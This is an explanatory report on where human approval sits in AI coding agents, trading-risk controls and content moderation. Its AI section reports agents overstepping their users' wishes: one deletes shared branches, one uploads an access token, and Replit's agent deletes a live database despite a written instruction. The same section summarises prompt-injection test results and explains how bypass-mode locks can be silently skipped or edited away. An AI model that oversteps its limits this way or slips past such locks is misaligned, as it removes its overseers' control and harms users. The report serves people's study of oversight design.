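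Anthropic has since ended the exemption for Enterprise plans in Claude Code. From version 2.1.283, the new default applies to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, according to Anthropic's current documentation. The main remaining exception is organisations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Their sessions start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, but their developers can still switch to auto mode.

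On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

From version 2.1.302, scripts that run Claude Code without an interactive session start in Manual mode. Since there is usually nobody to ask, the program refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for it beforehand. Interactive sessions, where a person is at the keyboard, rely on an automated reviewer by default.

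### What the automated reviewer catches

Replacing the person who approves actions matters less if the replacement is good. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version of one replacement. Actions that can't change anything go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project, which the developer can undo later. For all other actions, the reviewer that replaces the person reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

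The review has two stages: a quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reconsiders only what was flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut needless blocks from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent. But in Anthropic's test of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6 percent to 17 percent, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 9 and 30 percent.

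In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic judged auto mode a big improvement for people who had been bypassing approval but "arguably a regression" for those who read every request carefully. It argues for making the mode a default by citing evidence that few people read requests that carefully, including a study of 1,053 paid testers.

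Prompt injection is a separate problem from overeager agents. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such scenarios ten times each. Only 0.09 percent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded in bypass mode, so the reviewer in auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, and no attacks succeeded there. Codex's reviewer made a larger difference. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time under Full Access and 5.83 percent under Auto-Review, a reduction of about 70 percent. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

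Claude Code's reviewer is also fail-closed. If the server that performs the review gives no verdict on an action, the program denies the action.

### Damage with approval on and off

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent, asked to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to the models taking initiative that their users hadn't intended. It doesn't say whether anyone had approved the commands, so the cases are evidence that agents do damage, but not that missing approval caused it.

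In a well-known case from July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the live database. Lemkin had told it in writing to make no more changes without permission, but that instruction was only text for the model to read. The software had no approval gate to hold the command until he answered. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation, stating that instructions influence what the model tries to do, but only permission rules and modes change what the program allows.

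Approval doesn't reliably prevent damage either. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, versus 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. All the sessions came from a flagged group, so the percentages aren't rates for ordinary use. Developers also chose their own modes, and those who stayed in Manual mode may have been doing riskier work. Since many users have broad allow rules, a session that counts as manually approved may include harmful commands that no person saw. The figures do show that serious harm happens while human approval is formally on.

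### What an employer has to lock

An employer who wants a person to approve every shell command that changes something must do more than ban bypass mode. In Claude Code, the employer must also disable auto mode, in which a model gives most of the approvals. The program must be set to ignore permission rules that developers write for themselves, because one broad rule would remove the prompts. The employer's own allow rules must be narrow too.

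Two other defaults can undo this work. If the company runs commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and websites they can reach, Claude Code normally runs sandboxed commands without asking for approval, even if a general "ask" rule requires approval for every shell command. A developer can also still choose the mode that accepts file edits, which automatically approves common commands for moving and deleting files inside the project. To prevent that, an employer needs ask rules for those particular commands.

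GitHub's equivalent lock was incomplete at first. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* presented it in June 2026 as a way to stop Copilot from automatically skipping permission prompts. According to an older copy of GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference*, the lock blocked the combined bypass options in the command-line version but not some individual ones, such as the option to approve all tools. According to GitHub's current *Enterprise managed settings*, the individual options now have no effect when the lock is on.

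The lock doesn't disable assisted permissions, which an administrator has to turn off separately. Yet GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* says that by banning bypass mode, "you ensure that a person reviews each of these actions". This is wrong if a developer turns on assisted permissions, because a model then approves the actions it classifies as safe. Read-only operations and anything that matches an allow rule also go ahead without a prompt. A company that copied GitHub's sentence into a contract could be in breach from the first day, even if the lock worked as designed.

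Employers can also use managed settings to remove human approval. Garner Health, a US company, used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted the mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. If this is common, allowing only Manual mode may lead some developers to write broader rules or use another tool.

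### Which policy takes precedence

In a few cases, a developer's own setting applies despite a managed one, but only if it is stricter. An employer's managed policies can also conflict with one another. The employer can deliver a policy from the vendor's server, through device management (software that an IT department uses to control employees' computers), or as a file on each machine.

Anthropic ranks the server's policy first, then device management, then files. By default, Claude Code applies the highest-ranked policy that contains any setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. The ban on bypass mode isn't among the exceptions Anthropic lists.

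Suppose a company bans bypass mode through device management, and a different team later uses Anthropic's web console to choose a default model for all developers. The console's policy outranks the device policy, so the ban stops working even though nobody edited it. Claude Code shows no warning that it has skipped the device policy, but its status command lists the skipped policy. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can choose to combine the policies, so that the strictest version of each lock applies.

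Copilot's order is different, with device management ahead of the server and files last (GitHub, 2026). The order hardly matters for the ban on bypass mode, because the ban applies if any layer sets it, and no other layer can relax it. This is the safer design for a restriction, since a mistake in one policy can't cancel a ban set in another. However, an administrator who wants to lift the ban has to find every place where someone has set it.

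### When the policy doesn't arrive

Device management and files put the policy on the computer before the agent starts, but a policy on the vendor's server must first be downloaded. Claude Code requests it at startup and every hour, and keeps a copy on the machine for the next launch. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Copilot, which downloads the policy at each sign-in and refreshes it hourly.

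Because of the hourly check, an employer's stricter rules can take up to an hour to reach a developer's program. If an administrator bans bypass mode at 10:00, one minute after the program last checked, the ban arrives at 10:59. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds can run about 350 more commands before then.

Enforcement is weakest at the first launch on a new computer, because there is no saved copy of the server's policy. If the developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the policy, then opens the session whether or not it has arrived. Otherwise it doesn't wait, so the agent briefly works without the server's restrictions. If the request fails, Claude Code warns the developer and continues without the server's policy. Any policy already on the device still applies.

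Anthropic offers a fail-closed option that makes the program wait for a fresh policy and exit if it can't get one. GitHub has added an option with the same name for Copilot.

| The server can't deliver the policy | Claude Code by default | Claude Code, fail-closed | Copilot, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first launch | Starts without the server's policy | Exits, if a policy on the device has set the option | Restricts or blocks use, if a policy on the device has set the option |
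| On a later launch | Starts with the last saved policy | Exits | Ignores the saved policy and restricts or blocks use |

The condition in the first row is easy to overlook. Turning on the fail-closed option only on the server doesn't protect new computers, because Claude Code doesn't receive the setting until it first reaches the server. After that, it saves the setting and enforces it at later launches.

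If a company with 200 developers uses the fail-closed option and Anthropic's server is unreachable for two hours, none of the developers can start a new session in that time. This is presumably why both vendors leave the option off unless the customer asks for it. For a company that relies on human approval to protect a live payment system, two hours without the agent may be less harmful than the risk of it running without approval. Anthropic can also require the policy for Team and Enterprise accounts, in which case a developer whose machine has neither the policy nor a recent copy can't start a session.

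Both vendors are stricter about damaged policies than about missing ones. Claude Code won't start if a policy file on the device isn't in a valid format. If the format is valid but a lock has an invalid value, recent versions treat the lock as on, and Copilot does the same with its ban on bypass mode. But if Claude Code doesn't have permission to read the file and no other policy is present, it starts without the policy, so an administrator who restricts access to the file too tightly can disable the policy by accident.

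### Who can still remove the lock

Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The program on the developer's computer reads the policy and applies it to itself, so a user who controls that computer can bypass it. On a computer the company doesn't manage, the user can do this without administrator rights.

Device management is stronger because the operating system can protect the policy from ordinary users. But developers often have administrator rights on their own machines, which let them edit the policy. An employer can have its device management software restore the policy on a schedule, which limits how long an edit lasts but doesn't prevent it. An employer that needs more certainty has to withhold administrator rights or run the agent on computers that developers don't control.

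A lock in one product also doesn't apply to others. Anthropic's managed settings restrict Claude Code, but not a developer who reaches the same models through a different tool. In VS Code, developers can run Claude and Codex agents alongside Copilot, but those agents can't enforce Copilot's managed settings. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that VS Code therefore disables both agents by default when any such settings apply. Since version 1.147, an administrator can permit them by name, but they then run without Copilot's permission rules.

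An owner of the company's Anthropic account can also lift the ban on bypass mode in the web console, and developers' programs will apply the change within about an hour. Anthropic's audit log records who made the change, with references to the old and new values. GitHub stores its server-managed policy as a file in a code repository, where the history records each change and the company can have a second person review it first. The company's customers can't see either record. They have to rely on what the company tells them about which mode its agents use, unless they have something like remote attestation (a signed statement from a chip about the software and settings a machine has loaded).

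## Who may override a block or raise a limit in a trading firm?

The trader who places an order can usually dismiss a warning about it, but cannot override a hard limit. Under EU rules, if a firm's own controls block an order, the firm may send it only after risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it. US rules require the brokerage firm to keep control of the limits itself, but largely let it decide which employees can raise them. Regulators have still found traders who changed limits without approval, and managers who set limits too high to stop serious mistakes.

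### What people still do

Professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators. When a trader decides to sell a million shares, for example, an algorithm may split the order into many smaller ones and pick the time and price for each. ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading even if the trader has to authorise the sale first.

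Nobody could approve each of those smaller orders in time. Instead, people set limits on what the system may send, respond to its warnings, watch outgoing orders, and stop trading if something looks wrong. The limits are oversight settings, like the payment tool's 1,000-dollar threshold, but the system rejects an order above a hard trading limit rather than holding it for a clerk's approval.

In the United States, a human check before the trade is rarely enough by itself. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, say in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may rely on manual checks only if the whole trade is manual. An example is a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to carry out the trade, an automated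 control must check the order first, to protect the market from people's mistakes as well as software faults.

### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block is a limit that the person placing the order cannot override, and a soft block is a warning that they can dismiss. Firms often apply both to the same quantity. In 2022, Citigroup's London traders had a soft block at 50 million dollars and a hard block at 2 billion dollars for each stock in a basket (a group of stocks traded together). If nothing else was wrong with the order, 30 million dollars of one stock would go through without a warning, 300 million would go through if the trader dismissed the warning, and 3 billion would be blocked.

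The hard block was 40 times as high as the soft one. The main check on the value of an order between the two was the judgement of the person who had just entered it.

### How a 58-million-dollar sale became 444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. Two British regulators later investigated what happened. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises large financial firms.

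According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), one of the tools for building such a basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system at 08:54. The form had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created orders worth $444 billion, covering 349 stocks in 13 countries.

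The trader then checked the total in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down and the system used a price of minus 1 instead, so the field showed minus 58 million. The trader expected that number and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. A warning at the bottom of the list came from a soft block on baskets above $100 million. That warning might have revealed the mistake, but the system lacked the price data to display the basket's value. The pop-up offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the first without scrolling down, which dismissed all 646 soft warnings.

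The hard blocks still stopped 58 orders, each above 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares. The system then prompted the trader to confirm the other 291 orders and showed their total value, about 196 billion dollars. The trader clicked "OK", and the orders went to an algorithm that would spread the sales over the day.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
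| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automated controls suspended them during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Whole basket | 349 | $444 billion |

The values are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. The regulators also divide the total in two ways. Hard blocks stopped 248 billion dollars and let 196 billion through. The execution system then refused seven more orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The FCA's short summary counts these orders as blocked, which gives 255 billion blocked and 189 billion sent to the algorithm.

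The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering them. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

The trader approved this trade when the system asked for confirmation, even though it displayed a figure more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. Another confirmation box for the same person would probably not have helped much. Traders were also used to these pop-ups. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk told the firm that the pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

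### The people who were watching

Citigroup also had staff who monitored orders after traders sent them. The team responsible for this desk's orders was on leave that day, and at 08:48 it had handed over to a team that normally watched clients' orders. The covering team received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million, and didn't escalate any of them. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market, and phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find the cause of the fall.

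A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The risk team emailed the covering team at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk system showed that the desk had sold far more than it had bought and the gap was growing. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders.

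The automated controls did much better than the people monitoring them, suspending $163 billion of orders. One control, which suspended trading in a stock if the price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived, could have done more. Its threshold had been 5 percent until March 2020, when staff raised it because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. An expiry date would have forced someone to reconsider it. Citigroup restored the 5 percent threshold four days after the incident.

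### The limit that only New York had

Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important control, a hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, set at 4 billion dollars by 2022, but London had only the soft block at 100 million. The FCA concluded that a hard block like New York's would have cancelled the entire order.

London also had a hard block that compared an order's size with the stock's average daily trading volume, but it covered only orders sent straight to an exchange or outside broker. This order went through Citigroup's algorithms, where the same check was only a soft block. By 13 May, 11 days after the incident, Citigroup had added both missing hard blocks. Firms can evidently add such limits quickly, so cost probably doesn't explain the nine-year delay.

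Even the new limit of 4 billion dollars is 69 times the intended sale, so the block on baskets won't stop an order that a trader makes 50 times too large. Other blocks may stop it, and Citigroup also cut the limit for a single stock from 2 billion dollars to 250 million.

The PRA found wider problems with who controlled the limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients. A risk committee should have approved the changes, but the traders didn't know that. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so the traders don't appear to have been trying to escape control. Still, anyone who relied on the committee's approval would have been wrong about who set the limit.

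Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody in the region checked whether traders were right to override soft blocks. They also found that the technology department had still not made a limit change six months after staff requested it.

In another case, Citigroup staff asked in January 2021 for the removal of some checks that duplicated earlier ones, and a software bug disabled three other controls as well. That May, the firm's system sent about 600 orders a second in a single share to an exchange, and it had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. Monitoring staff received no alert because the bug had disabled the control that would have triggered one.

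### Knight Capital: watching without a way to stop

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than 460 million dollars on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software installation. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a flag, a stored value that determines which function a program uses. Knight's engineers had reused the flag, which once turned on a function that the company stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

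The new software was supposed to replace that function on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag turned on the old function. Engineers had moved its share counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function, so it no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

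Knight's staff were on the loop, but their monitoring software didn't display limits or send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in one account. That account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it had no effect on the orders. Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

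Knight also had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair the system while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

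A hard block on the firm's total exposure would have reduced the loss regardless of the cause. The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to an earlier accident in October 2011, when a desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Merrill Lynch: limits that were too high

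A hard block is of little use if its limit is too high. The SEC announced in *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) that Merrill had set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". For one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, about 63 days' trading. Some other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut those to 50,000 after the investigation began.

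The SEC found that Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In April 2013, shares in the software company Qualys fell 99 percent and recovered within seconds. The cause was an order to sell 381,020 shares through the wrong algorithm, according to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* on the law blog SEC Actions. A limit of 5 million shares would have allowed an order 13 times that size.

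Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of these limits. ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, published similar findings by its exchanges, which said the trading desks themselves had set some of the limits. A desk has reason to prefer a high limit, because it loses business whenever a block stops a legitimate order, while other investors bear part of the cost of a crash.

Merrill regularly reviewed its controls. The reviewers confirmed that the blocks worked as designed, but they did not ask whether the limits were low enough to catch a mistake. For example, the 5-million-share block would have passed such a review if it stopped a test order of 6 million shares.

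### What US Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders to an exchange or a similar trading system, whether for themselves or for customers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake.

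These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer, such as a hedge fund that trades through the broker's connection, cannot raise its own limit. SEC staff add that only the broker providing the access may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. That broker may delegate some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to another broker that knows the end customer better.

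The rule requires supervisory procedures but doesn't specify who inside the broker may raise a limit, whether a trader, a desk head or a risk manager. The SEC's staff accept that a broker may raise a credit or capital limit after blocking an order if the change is appropriate and follows the firm's procedures, and the broker records the reasons. This is staff guidance, which the Commission itself has not approved.

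The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. This makes it harder for a chief executive to blame a technician, but the certification is only as reliable as the information the chief executive has. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC judged that this did not certify that the controls actually complied. The wording was an honest drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and they and the chief executive all believed that the firm was following the rule, but its controls failed less than five months later.

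Fines are probably a weaker incentive than the accidents. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about a fortieth of what it lost in 45 minutes. Merrill's $12.5 million penalty was the largest under the rule at the time. But a broker whose mistakes mostly hurt other investors has less to fear from an accident, so the fine matters more.

### What EU rules add

Article 15 of RTS 6, the EU's detailed standard for algorithmic trading, lets a firm submit an order that its pre-trade controls have blocked, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated individual must authorise it.

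Limiting the exception to a specific trade is important. Suppose a firm blocks orders above 10 million dollars, and a pension fund wants to sell shares worth 14 million. If the firm overrides the block for that sale, the limit stays at 10 million for every other order. If it raises the limit to 15 million instead, mistaken orders between 10 and 15 million will also get through until someone restores the old limit.

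Article 15 also requires the system to shut down after an algorithm has repeated a set number of executions, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Trading therefore remains stopped if that person does nothing, whereas at Knight it continued until someone found the right thing to turn off.

Under ESMA's February 2026 briefing, a block isn't hard if a trader or the trading desk can override it. Traders should not be able to get past a hard block by changing its limit or by any indirect route. Another person's consent isn't enough either, without a thorough review of the limit first. Risk management and compliance staff should take part in any change to the limit.

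RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring by both the trader and a separate risk function. In the briefing, ESMA explains that the head of a trading desk is not independent of its traders, and that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge them. A firm therefore can't meet the requirement by having the desk head watch the orders and a technician watch the system.

ESMA accepts that traders may dismiss soft blocks on their own, but recommends making this harder, for instance by having them retype the order's details. It also recommends alerting the monitoring staff when an order triggers several soft blocks. Retyping might well have exposed the error at Citigroup, since the trader would have had to enter the value or quantity a second time. The extra alert would have been less useful, because the staff receiving it were already ignoring 284 other alerts.

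The briefing followed a review that ESMA and national regulators began after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which coincided with Citigroup's error. The briefing isn't binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it. But national regulators can use it in inspections, so a firm that calls an overridable warning a hard block now has more reason to expect questions.

### What the rules achieve, and where firms still fail

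These rules rightly separate the person who wants the trade from the person who can lift the block, because a trader with an impatient client is badly placed to judge whether a limit is too strict. EU rules require this separation explicitly, while in the United States it depends more on each firm's procedures.

They do less to ensure that the limits are sensible. ESMA lets firms choose their own limits, although it expects them to document their reasons with data and count how often each block triggers. A count of zero over several years could mean that the traders are careful or that the limit is far too high. Merrill's managers could have followed a perfect approval procedure and still approved a limit of 25 million shares.

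Recent findings suggest that US firms still struggle with both problems. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists common failures under *Market Access Rule* in the 2026 edition of its guidance. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels for their business or couldn't show why they had chosen them. Some changed credit and capital limits during the day without requiring approval or recording a reason, and some had no adequate procedure for returning temporarily raised limits to their old values.

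Other firms exempted whole types of order from their price checks or let an exchange set their limits. FINRA's list shows that firms still make the same mistakes 15 years after the rule took effect. FINRA doesn't report how many firms made each mistake, though, so we can't tell from the list whether practice has improved since Knight and Merrill.

FINRA also describes how better firms handle soft blocks. When an order triggers one, staff follow written steps and record why they released the order, and a supervisor separately reviews those reasons. Releasing an order then requires more than a click, but the process takes time, and a firm with hundreds of warnings per order would have to reduce their number before it could work this way.

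Enforcement cases can't show how many accidents the rules have prevented, since regulators rarely publish a case about an order that a firm stopped. Outsiders also can't see a firm's limits while they are in force. Investors learned only after an SEC investigation that Merrill had allowed orders of 5 million shares in a thinly traded stock.

### When an AI agent places the order

ESMA says some firms now use advanced AI to generate trading signals that conventional algorithms act on, often with no human intervention. It expects these firms to take this into account when they set their limits, and warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

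Retail customers are starting to use agents as well. Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) reports that the US brokerage Robinhood introduced trading agents for millions of users in September 2026 and lets them choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Customers can create their own agents in the app, and the agents trade by themselves, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Agentic Trading* (2026). Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that Robinhood's earlier AI trading tools had led US lawmakers to question the SEC about investor protection.

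Rule 15c3-5 doesn't stop customers from turning off approval of each trade if their broker makes it optional. The rule's automated limits apply to every order the broker sends to an exchange, whether a person or a program created it, but they exist to protect the broker and the market. They can block an agent's order for more shares than the customer can pay for, but the agent could still lose the customer's $5,000 in a series of small, bad trades.

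## What decides whether a person reviews a content moderation decision?

Whether a person reviews a moderation decision usually depends on a numerical threshold. Large platforms use software to score how likely a post is to break their rules, then compare the score with stored thresholds to decide whether to remove the post, send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone. A platform can change these thresholds at any time, and users seldom find out. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved its thresholds in both directions since 2023, and both Meta and TikTok have been replacing reviewers with AI. EU law lets a platform remove a post without human review, but a person must be involved if the user complains.

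### How a score sends a post to a reviewer

Software called a classifier scores each post from 0 to 1 for each kind of violation, such as hate speech or nudity. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 posts that score 0.95 break the rule. The platform needs two thresholds. It automatically removes posts that score above the higher one, sends posts between the two to human reviewers, and leaves the rest alone unless a user reports them.

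Suppose 100,000 posts a day score above a classifier's threshold for flagging. The platform automatically removes the 40,000 that score at least 0.95 and sends the other 60,000 to reviewers. If someone lowers the removal threshold to 0.80, the software removes 85,000 posts and reviewers get only 15,000. If 15 percent of the additional 45,000 removed posts did not break the rules, the platform wrongly removes 6,750 posts a day that a reviewer would have seen before the change.

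Reviewers would have got some of those 6,750 wrong too, and their time is expensive. At 30 seconds a post, the lower threshold saves 375 hours of review a day.

Raising the threshold again doesn't necessarily restore human review. The platform could return to 0.95 but send lower-scoring posts to reviewers only if a user reports them. It would then wrongly remove fewer posts, but most of the 60,000 posts would stay up without human review.

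### Meta's lower thresholds in the Gaza war

In October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, Meta lowered the confidence its software needed before suppressing "hostile speech" from the Palestinian territories. The threshold fell from the usual 80 percent to 25 percent, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by The Intercept (2023). It applied to hiding comments, not deleting posts. The Journal's headline, cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office to Meta, also refers to "suppressing comments".

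Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the new threshold as 40 percent. The two figures probably describe different areas, with the lower one for the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews also reports that Instagram saw five to ten times as many comments as usual in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, which is probably why the threshold changed.

With a well-calibrated classifier, three out of four comments that scored exactly 25 percent would have been harmless. A smaller share of higher-scoring comments would have been harmless, so the overall error rate was probably below 75 percent, but Meta did not publish it. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh (2023) named the lower threshold as one of the main reasons Meta was over-moderating Palestinian content.

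Meta also lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed content during the conflict. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review some of its moderation decisions, reported that these changes were meant to be temporary but Meta had not reversed them by 11 December 2023. Meta may have kept them deliberately, since the war was still going on, but its users had no way to know when they would end.

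In one of the Board's cases from those weeks, Meta's software removed an Instagram video showing the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal. Both decisions relied on a classifier's score, and no person looked at the video either time. Meta restored the video after the Board took up the case.

Software can also leave a post up without human review. In another decision, the Oversight Board considered three posts supporting Palestinians that users wanted Meta to remove. An automated tool assessed the users' appeals, and Meta closed all three without human review. The Board agreed with Meta that the posts should stay up, so the lack of human review did not affect the outcome.

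### Meta's higher thresholds in 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change in the opposite direction. Meta's filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations, and would need "much higher confidence" before taking anything down. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported the post. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off, because Meta would miss more harmful material but remove fewer innocent posts.

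FIRE, a US free-speech group, took the announcement to mean that several human reviewers would have to agree on any removal. Meta later gave a narrower account in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It said it had raised its thresholds, turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, and required several layers of review "in some cases". Those layers may not all have involved people, since Meta had said in January that it was using language models to give a second opinion on some content.

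In its first-quarter report, Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. By August, the reduction was more than 75 percent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Some of this reduction required no gain in accuracy, because a platform that removes fewer posts also removes fewer by mistake. But Meta also estimated that people saw about as much harmful content as before for most types of violation. If that's right, many of the earlier removals had done little to reduce the harmful content people saw.

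Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* criticises reliance on user reports as anachronistic. Reports do give users some influence over which posts Meta reviews, but members of a private group may never report a post they all approve of.

### Who reviews the change itself

Meta also changed how it approves new features and updates to its algorithms. Until 2025, people carried out nearly all of its internal reviews of risks to privacy, children and public debate. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), based on internal documents, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of these reviews.

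Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launching, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. NPR found that Meta was considering this process even for sensitive areas, such as risks to young people and the spread of violent content.

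*Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, published by The Decoder, reports Meta's reply that it would automate only low-risk decisions, keep people for complex ones, and put products in the EU through a separate process. The documents cover important updates to algorithms and to the rules on what users may share, though they don't describe a threshold change going through the new process. Software could therefore end up approving a change that takes reviewers out of moderation, depending largely on how the product team answered the questionnaire.

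### TikTok's moderators

TikTok has cut its moderation staff in several rounds. In October 2024, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) quoted the company as saying automated technology already removed 80 percent of the content that broke its rules. TikTok also expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety that year. A union representing 200 TikTok workers called the cuts shortsighted. The OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and risks, records further cuts in February 2025.

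Later that year, TikTok moved to close its moderation team in Berlin. Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok’s AI Moderation Gamble Faces German Union Resistance* reports that moderators there reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, which leaves less than 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. TikTok planned to divide the work between its parent company's algorithms and outside contractors, which it said would let it remove harmful content faster.

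In August 2025, TikTok told its London staff that it was considering ending moderation and quality assurance there, which put hundreds of jobs at risk. Neowin's *TikTok letting go of hundreds of UK moderators for AI systems* reports that the company wanted to concentrate the work in regional hubs and cited advances in large language models. The plan also affected staff in South and Southeast Asia. The OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025) records concerns about users' safety but no reported harm.

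These layoffs are poor evidence of how many decisions people still make. If a contractor in another country takes over a Berlin moderator's queue, a person still reviews the videos, though that person may know less about German politics. TikTok's 80 percent figure is more informative, but it covers only removals, not the videos that the software wrongly left up.

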